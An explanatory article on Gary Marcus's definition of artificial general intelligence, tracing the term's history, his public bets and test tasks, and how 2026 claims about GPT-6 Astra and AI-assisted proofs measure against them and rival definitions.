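# Gary Marcus on the definition of AGI and the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

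## Marcus's definition of AGI and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is not confined to particular tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about what more the term requires. The answer has mattered financially because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft signed a contract under which reaching AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

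Gary Marcus has disputed announcements of this kind for years. He is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought. He also writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. He argues that AGI already had a reasonably clear meaning, that he put it into words in 2022, and that companies and some researchers have since substituted something easier.

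### The term before Marcus

Early users of the term "AGI" wanted to contrast it with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one job. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do little else unless people reprogrammed it.

The term "AGI" came out of a search for a book title. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI" was already in use, but its opposite, "weak AI", sounded like an insult to people building existing systems, and philosophers used "strong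 AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2005. Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*.

Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues quote this as the original definition in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Goertzel was uneasy about the word "general" because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. He treated generality as a matter of degree.

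Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that the term AGI originally stood for "robust, flexible competence" across many environments and tasks. The early sources clearly include breadth, but robustness is harder to find in them. Neither Gubrud's definition nor Goertzel's recollection explicitly mentions reliability, although an army would presumably want it in anything that replaced a human mind.

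### The wording of May 2022

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied on 31 May with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 against it. To set the terms of the bet, he repeated a definition he had posted on Twitter a few days earlier, in which AGI was shorthand for any intelligence that was "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The Twitter post also included a parenthesis, "there might be many", which the letter replaced with an ellipsis. Marcus was allowing for more than one kind of general intelligence, so a machine could qualify without thinking as people do.

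In a later post, *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus mistakenly dates the definition to May 2023. Morris and colleagues date both the letter and the Twitter post to May 2022. The earlier date helps his case because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so he had fixed his wording before anyone could suspect him of raising the bar to exclude chatbots. But in the letter he calls the term "pretty vague" and gives that as his reason for defining it, while in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he writes that its meaning has been reasonably clear for a long time. The letter reads like an attempt to pin down a loose term, which makes it harder to accuse others of abandoning an established meaning.

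Marcus also cites endorsements of his definition. In a note to the letter he reports that Legg was happy with it, and in the later post he writes that Legg and Goertzel both "signed off" and that Peter Voss, who Marcus thinks probably coined the term independently, was "ok" with it. Marcus's account is the only evidence for Goertzel's and Voss's approval. There is some further evidence for Legg's, because he co-wrote *Levels of AGI*. *Levels of AGI* quotes Marcus's definition and credits it with capturing both generality and performance, then proposes a different scheme. It also cites a post by Legg from that same May, in which he used the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That description doesn't separately require reliability. Legg probably thought Marcus's wording was a fair description of AGI, but that doesn't mean he agreed to withhold the name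 from any machine that fell short of it.

### Four properties

Marcus has not defined his four terms individually, so readers have to infer their meanings from his examples and from ordinary usage. The easiest way to see what each term adds is to look for a system that has the other three qualities but lacks that one.

Generality is the range of different things a system can do. A chess engine is extremely reliable and finds moves that grandmasters miss, but it only plays chess. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) similarly describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow.

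Flexibility concerns how a system handles new tasks. In a 2023 post Marcus explained generality itself as "the ability to cope with new things", so the two words overlap in his usage, but a system can be broad without being flexible. *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs in one system, which cannot carry what it learns in one domain over to another. If every program in the bundle were excellent, the system would be broad and dependable, but it would still fail on the first job for which nobody had written a program. Morris and colleagues read "flexible" in roughly this way, as implying that the system can learn new skills.

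Resourcefulness is the least explained of the four. In ordinary use it means getting a job done when information or tools are missing. This fits the letter, where Marcus contrasts people's many techniques for reasoning from incomplete information with current systems' dependence on large amounts of data. The "coffee test", which Goertzel and others proposed in 2012, illustrates the idea. A robot enters an unfamiliar house and has to make coffee, which means finding the machine, working out its buttons and searching the cupboards. An assistant that accepted any kind of work, learned new kinds when taught and never made a mistake, but stopped whenever an instruction had a gap in it, would be general, flexible and reliable but of limited use. In their 2026 essay, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus list only flexibility, generality and reliability as core properties, so Marcus may now regard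 resourcefulness as part of flexibility.

Marcus has pressed hardest on reliability. His usual example is a chatbot that writes a fluent biography of anyone the user names but makes up some of the facts. Such a system covers an enormous range of subjects, adapts to unusual requests and can write a page from very little information, but the reader cannot trust the result. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, agree with him on this point. They do not consider a language model sufficiently general if it can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct.

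### The calculator argument

Marcus gave his fullest answer on how reliable an AGI should be in the 2023 post, after Legg had defined AGI by better-than-typical human performance. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, Marcus observes, yet nobody would want a calculator whose selling point was that it beat the average person, or even the best one. People expect a calculator to work every time, as they do an accelerator pedal. He concludes that an AGI should do what people ask of it, decline what it cannot do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference". On this view, beating an untrained person at most tasks is too low a bar, because outperforming people is not why anyone wants the machine.

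Marcus's argument has a weakness: his definition requires a machine to be about as reliable as humans, while his calculator example requires it to outperform the best human alive. A machine that made as many arithmetic mistakes as a careful accountant working by hand would satisfy the definition but fall short of the standard in the example. One fix is to compare the machine with a person who has the usual tools, since an accountant with a calculator gets the multiplication right and a general machine could use one too. This works for arithmetic but does little for a biography or a legal strategy, where "right every time" has no clear meaning because no tool guarantees the answer and competent people disagree about what a correct one would be.

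The part about declining holds up better, because it applies even where nobody can be right every time. It also has support from Legg's side, since Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for clarification or help as a prerequisite for generality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating even when the input flagged the uncertainty. This shows why a score for correct answers alone would miss what Marcus is after, although the experiment dates from 2025 and covers only one kind of judgment, so it cannot establish how well later models handle uncertainty.

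A machine that declined every request would never be wrong, but it would not be resourceful. That is a good reason to keep "resourcefulness" in the definition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Marcus and his co-authors support their definition by citing the best-known formal definition of intelligence, by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condenses a collection of definitions by psychologists and other experts into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes the aim as a "very general and flexible capacity to succeed", which is close to the first half of Marcus's wording.

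They then turn the sentence into mathematics. An agent π takes actions, and an environment μ answers each one with an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is bounded, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who notices and changes the guess earns more. No single fixed policy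 does well across all such games, and an agent with a high total therefore has to adapt.

The formula therefore includes both generality and flexibility, but it accounts for reliability only through the average. An agent that collects nine tenths of the available reward on every attempt scores the same as one that collects all of it nine times out of ten and nothing on the tenth, while Marcus objects specifically to occasional total failures. The measure also doesn't compare machines with humans. Legg and Hutter rejected an IQ-style comparison with a population, arguing that some machines might outperform others by orders of magnitude and that the distribution would keep shifting as technology improved. Their scale runs from trivial agents to perfect ones without marking where AGI begins, and Marcus tries to mark that point with his definition.

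Treating Legg and Hutter as allies raises a further difficulty. Their framework does not consider how an agent works inside; any rule for choosing actions counts, including a human pushing buttons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to this way of judging intelligence, by behavior without looking at the mechanism. The two positions are compatible if mechanism matters only as evidence of how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried. If mechanism is part of what intelligence is, the positions conflict, and Marcus's 2022 wording, which describes only what a system can do, would need an addition.

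*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the formula a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### What the definition leaves open

"Human intelligence" could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist in each field. Morris and colleagues ask which people Legg's definition refers to, and the question applies equally to Marcus's. Their own scheme uses percentiles. A "Competent" AGI performs, on most cognitive tasks, at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that lists Marcus among its 33 authors, instead uses the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", which is a higher standard than the typical person.

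Marcus also did not attach an error rate to "reliability", one of the four properties in his definition. A rate that is tolerable for film summaries would be intolerable for drug doses. The 2025 paper does not set a single rate for all tasks either, and it gives reliability a smaller role than Marcus did. It divides cognition into ten components worth 10 percent each and names avoiding invented facts as one part of one component, the retrieval of long-term memories.

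On a literal reading, Marcus's definition doesn't let strength in one property make up for weakness in another, because it joins its four terms with "and" and "with". Legg and Hutter's sum does allow this, since high rewards in some environments offset failures in others. Hendrycks and colleagues fall in between. They add up scores, which gave GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, a total of 57 percent despite a zero for storing new long-term memories. But they reserve the name AGI for 100 percent, and they warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia. Requiring every property at once may also run into trade-offs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whom Scientific American quotes in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, points out that young children learn fast and flexibly and are poor long-term planners for the same reason. She concludes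 that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Marcus needs to assume only that human adults strike some workable balance and that a machine could match it.

Marcus's definition does not specify whether an AGI needs a body. One of the five tasks in his letter to Musk, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, requires a robot. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skill, and the 2025 paper deliberately excludes it. However, Marcus's terms for the bet required only three of the five tasks, so a machine without a body could have won it for Musk.

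## The tests Marcus proposed, and how AI stands against them

Marcus adapted the five tasks in his letter to Musk from a list that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with Metaculus, a forecasting site. In the letter Marcus predicts that in 2029 AI will still be unable to do the following, starting with what most people find easiest:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them.
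2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a user who is not an expert. Gluing existing libraries together does not count.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

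Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the tests. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system has to pass them, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". A week after the letter, Musk had not replied, but the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others had matched Marcus's money. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced the higher stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

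### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made a bet on a different list with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The ten-to-one odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

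They kept the film, the novel, the code and the proofs, and left out the kitchen, partly so that the bet would not turn on advances in hardware. The six additions are:

- write brief biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious inventions;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases;
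- write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction;
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays;
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.

The system must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. The film must now be new to the system, and the system may not read reviews of it. This closes a gap in the 2022 wording, because a model's internet training data probably includes plot summaries of most famous films, so it could describe one without watching it.

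A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide. They can accept some tailoring of a system to a task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but not ten completely separate systems. This is looser than the single-system rule Marcus added to the Musk offer six months earlier. The terms are also vague about how often a system has to succeed. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement pointed out that a model could produce one legal brief without an invented case by a fluke.

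### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Marcus returned to the ten tasks in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the 3 September press briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) gives another part of his answer, in which he left the question to the reader but added that "for me personally, I do think we're there".

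Huang's post three days later had no such hedges. He credited 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips with the achievement, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). In March, according to R&D World, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. If AGI in that sense existed in March, Astra did not bring it about in September, so Huang presumably meant something else in September, but he didn't explain what.

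Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes him calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang obviously does, which is a reason to discount his word but has no bearing on what Astra can do.

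In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was more positive about the model itself and accepted that it looked like a genuine advance. He felt vindicated by reports that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, since he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

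That score is debatable for the video-game task. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and rules. Earlier leading models scored about 1 percent, according to Forrester. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human player. The higher score seems to deserve more weight when comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, though the standard set-up is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The runs that ARC Prize lists in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, far below the million dollars that the bet allows per task.

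Marcus knew of these results when he wrote that no AI had succeeded. Astra has at least made progress on the task, though Marcus could correctly reply that "almost any new video game" covers far more than puzzles built for a benchmark. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

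A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to the Marcus–Brundage tasks. OpenAI's own figures varied widely: 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. For many of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence, the society found no direct evaluation of Astra. Its entries for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something that its design does not explain, rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. These gaps leave Huang's claim unsupported but don't refute it, because Astra may have abilities that nobody has measured.

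### The five tasks in 2026

Marcus's predictions for Musk concern 2029, so a task that AI still cannot do doesn't count in his favor yet. The evidence also differs a lot from task to task.

**Films and novels.** The AGI Society quotes Astra's benchmark scores, but none of those benchmarks requires a system to watch a film or read a novel. Language models could already answer questions about stories in 2022, so any dispute would probably be over the words "accurately" and "reliably", to which Marcus attached no numbers. Some questions about films also have no agreed answer. When a reader raised this about the later bet, one of the two bettors replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", followed by considerations in each direction. A current model might well satisfy a judge like that on one new film, but scores in mathematics or computer use are little help in predicting whether it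 would do so on twenty in a row.

**The kitchen.** Astra works inside software, as Axios describes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and has no body. It could presumably plan a meal. The hard part is for a robot to find and handle things safely in a room it has never seen, and Astra's scores offer no evidence on that ability. In the letter, Marcus rated a general-purpose domestic robot as far more difficult than a self-driving car because every home is different.

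**Proofs.** AI has come closest on this test. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude models. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library have verified it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had used Astra to formalize and check a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had found the solution.

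Marcus instead asked for a system that can convert arbitrary proofs from the existing literature into formal ones. Mathematicians write those proofs for other mathematicians. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe them as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and not infrequently "peppered with small mistakes", so a system has to work out what the author left unsaid. A system that writes its own proof in Lean doesn't have this problem. A system that converts a proof also has to state the theorem faithfully, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement it is given.

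The bet with Brundage includes a version of the task that someone could run now. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rest on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that need only a little reading beyond them. The system has to convert 20 papers from different areas and get them all right. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs make it likely that the best systems of late 2026 would do well on this, but they might still fail by getting one paper wrong.

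**Code.** Marcus's programming test requires AI to produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description in ordinary words. The Riemann proof is also an enormous piece of computer code, and all of it has passed a checker, but it doesn't meet the test because an expert directed the work and the target was an exact mathematical statement. An engineer supervising AI agents as they translated a large program into another language wouldn't meet it either, since the old program would serve as a precise specification.

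AI shows plenty of signs of competence at this task. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra built a 3D game while handling other jobs, and Reece, a professional programmer, writes that AI now produces better code than he can. Neither report establishes that the code had no bugs. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours if the required success rate is 50 percent, but for only 70 minutes if it is 80 percent. If that pattern continues at higher rates, reliability is the difficult part of this task too. But few human programmers reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. Marcus's definition requires only reliability comparable to people's, so a machine could fail this task and still satisfy the definition.

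On the published evidence, AI has not met the exact wording of any of the five tests. But Musk would win if a single system could pass the ones on films, novels and proofs.

### The 2025 definition

Marcus also co-authored a test that gives partial credit. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on decades of psychological testing, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and the newer GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

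GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its total doesn't show how the best models would score now. But newer models may share its weakness in long-term memory. Forrester writes that Astra lost what it had learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games when the run ended, and Huxiu writes that the notation Astra invented for one task did not carry over to the next. The proofs of 2026 may be impressive, but mathematics is only one of the ten abilities.

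Marcus has backed two tests, and the same machine could pass one and fail the other. The paper's human standard is a well-educated adult, who isn't expected to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, so a machine could score 100 percent and Brundage could still lose his bet. Brundage could also win with a machine that falls short of 100 percent, because the bet has no separate test of long-term memory.

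### Whether prize-level work belongs in the test

Readers objected to this as soon as the bet appeared. One commented that the books, screenplays and discoveries were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that Marcus had got a good deal. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made a similar point six months earlier in an email that Marcus (2024) published. Kurzweil defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and he considers matching the best poets a higher bar. Musser cites Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who treats how intelligent a system is as independent of how general it is. On that view, the early language models were already general, although barely articulate.

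The terms of the bet strengthen the objection. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, but only seven can be done without prize-level work. A system that did all seven would still have to write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. The offer to Musk, by contrast, required three tasks out of five, and by Marcus's own account ordinary untrained people can do three of them.

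Marcus replies that AGI was never only about matching ordinary people. In his 2023 post, he recalls that before the excitement over language models "we all took for granted" that it meant more, and he complains about a drop from the Star Trek computer to "better than Joe Sixpack". This is a good reason to require more than the average person can do, especially in reliability, but it does not justify requiring an Oscar-winning screenplay. His own definition requires intelligence "comparable to (or beyond)" human intelligence, which people have without being able to write such a screenplay.

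Marcus and Brundage took the tasks in their bet from two essays, on criteria for AGI and for intelligence on par with leading humans, and agreed that success on eight would be "strong evidence" of generality. A machine could be general and still fall short of eight, so missing the threshold would prove little. Marcus claims that no AI has succeeded on *any* of the tasks. If that holds up, it is much stronger evidence against Astra being general, because the tasks include understanding films and novels that ordinary adults follow easily.

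The discovery task also looks closer than it did in 2024. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months. The terms of the bet likewise allow little or no human involvement. He also called the proof long and inelegant, though the terms do not mention length or elegance. He had heard of no new techniques in it, which might affect whether it counts as "paradigm-shifting".

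He also compared the proof to Deep Blue, because the proof relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that has little use elsewhere. The comparison is only partly fair, because people use Claude for many other kinds of work, and only the proof-checking machinery was specialized. Marcus's stronger point is that a computer can confirm a correct proof but not a correct business decision. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes much the same observation and finds it alarming. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI.

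In October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) did not rule out that the model was "a legitimate step toward AGI". He objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so outsiders could not tell how far the ability extended beyond mathematics.

### Whether Marcus moved his own bar

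Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write the 2025 definition and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage had set the ten tasks about ten months before the definition came out, so in September 2026 he was choosing the harder of two existing tests. That choice is still open to criticism, because he had signed the easier one. Forrester believes that "competent AGI" has arrived, but the AI it describes works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

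Marcus's best-known reply to the charge is "Whose goal post changed? Not mine." He wrote that in 2023 about his definition, whose wording he had fixed the year before, so it doesn't address his later changes to the tests. Some of those changes made the tests easier, such as dropping the kitchen test, narrowing the range of proofs and allowing systems some tailoring. The single-system rule made the wording of the Musk offer stricter, but it was a fair clarification, because the letter had already justified the threshold of three by "the general part" of AGI. The prize-level tasks and the threshold of eight together made the tests substantially harder.

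Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls a skeptic who did worse than Marcus. Within a week of the Riemann proof, this colleague argued that AI lacks creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus at least wrote his tests down years in advance, so anyone can compare them. If one system can do everything on the Brundage list except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries by the end of 2027, Brundage would lose with seven tasks out of ten. The same system would have met four of the five tasks in the letter to Musk, one more than Musk needed.

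## The definitions Marcus rejects

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus accuses others of redefining AGI so that machines can reach it sooner. His targets include OpenAI's charter, a later threshold based on profits, two researchers who announced in 2023 that AGI already existed, and writers who never define the term. He had already made the same complaint about Shane Legg.

### Legg's standard

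In 2023 Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and wrote that he thought AGI was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted a standard so high that most humans would fail it, and he took this as a sign of how much progress AI had made.

Marcus replied by comparing Legg's definition to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He described his own definition as more ambitious than "beats most (untrained) humans most of the time". That understates Legg's standard, which was "virtually all" tasks. Marcus's examples also don't distinguish the two standards. He doubted that machines could cope with unusual situations on the road, summarize a new film, write a summary without inventing anything, or learn a game's rules from an explanation and stick to them. Ordinary people can do all of these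 things, so a machine that couldn't would fail Legg's test too.

Legg would call a machine AGI if it were slightly better than a typical person at everything and made nearly as many mistakes. Marcus's calculator argument implies that it isn't, though his written definition may not exclude it.

Marcus also called Legg's wording a redefinition, but the evidence is against him. In May 2022 Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He gave almost the same description in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, adding "possibly more". "Better than typical" is a slightly stricter standard than those descriptions.

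Legg has since divided AGI into two stages, The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The ordinary tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage belong to the first stage and the prize-level ones to the second. Marcus could accept both stages and still refuse to call the first one AGI, but he and Legg would then disagree only about the label.

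### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter applies the term AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues, including Legg, like that this definition focuses on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that economic value offers a possible measure. But they note that it could leave out abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, that may have no clear price. A system might also be able to do a job that the law or public opinion prevents it from doing, so they would ask whether it could do the work, even if no one has put it to use.

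Marcus objects that the charter leaves out flexibility and resourcefulness. He imagines companies replacing every job, one at a time, with a separate specialized system for each. That would be impressive, he writes, but not general. The charter's wording does allow this, because it refers to "systems" in the plural and does not require any one of them to do more than one job.

It's less clear that the scenario could happen. Jobs keep changing, and a bookkeeper may face a new tax rule or a client whose records make no sense. If specialized programs failed at every such surprise, people would have to keep repairing them, which would hardly make them "highly autonomous". To handle the surprises themselves, the programs would each need considerable flexibility within their own field. But the charter only refers to "most" work, so people could still do the minority of jobs that consist of building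 new programs. Marcus's counterexample is therefore far-fetched but consistent with the charter. A definition that required a single system to do the work would exclude it.

Marcus also calls the charter definition a "retrenchment", which suggests a lower standard, but Morris and colleagues rank it two levels above Legg's earlier definition. They match it with "Virtuoso AGI", their level for systems that perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. This makes sense, because a machine that outperforms humans at most paid work has to beat people who do the work for a living. Read literally, the charter also covers physical jobs, although Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter therefore requires less generality than Marcus does, but more skill in most fields.

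### The claim that AGI arrived in 2023

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, went much further than Legg. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that ChatGPT and its competitors already had the most important part of AGI, generality. They counted five kinds of generality: the models handled many topics, many tasks, several types of input such as text and images, dozens of languages, and instructions for tasks new to them.

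Most of the argument depends on the last of these. Engineers train a narrow system for specific tasks, but a language model will attempt a new task that a user describes. One of the essay's examples is finding "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They wrote that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

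Marcus and Ernest Davis replied with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They disputed the claim that the models could competently do "pretty much any information task", as long as people can describe the task in words and score the result. The models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or work out family relationships, and Marcus and Davis doubted that a model could cross-examine a hostile witness. They also denied that a system is generally intelligent because it is useful for tasks its designers didn't plan for. Graphics chips, developed for video games, later became useful for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, but this doesn't make them AGI.

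The comparison with chips is weak because people had to write a new program for each use of a chip, while a language model works from a description. But the same point counts against ENIAC as a model for AGI, since people had to program it for every job. That made it a general-purpose tool, and nobody would call it a general intelligence.

Marcus and Davis had a stronger case about competence. They report that Legg, when asked, diplomatically agreed that his Google colleagues had lowered the bar. Morris and colleagues classify the essay's definition as "Emerging AGI", the lowest AI level in their scheme, for systems that equal or somewhat outperform an unskilled human. Since that label includes "AGI", Legg and his co-authors were willing to apply the term, with a qualifier, to the chatbots that Marcus excluded.

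Some of the 2023 counterexamples, such as arithmetic, are now out of date because language models have become much better at math. Musser reports a further argument from Agüera y Arcas, who suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and a model that can use language can also call on other programs where it is weak. Musser points out that people are different, because some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do math or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

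This explains how a system trained on one task could become broad, but Marcus's main objection was never about breadth. If generality is independent of the level of intelligence, as Agüera y Arcas holds, a machine that attempted everything and did nearly all of it badly would count as AGI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raised a different objection, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

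### Writing about AGI without defining it

Marcus also complains about essays that discuss the implications of AGI without committing to a definition of it. His examples were a post by an engineer at X and a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is a newer example. Altman repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone and discusses democracy, prosperity and safety, but he does not define AGI.

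A writer can reasonably do this when nothing depends on the exact threshold. Altman's point about using AI to secure open-source software applies whether or not anyone calls the AI general. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles as focusing increasingly on the present.

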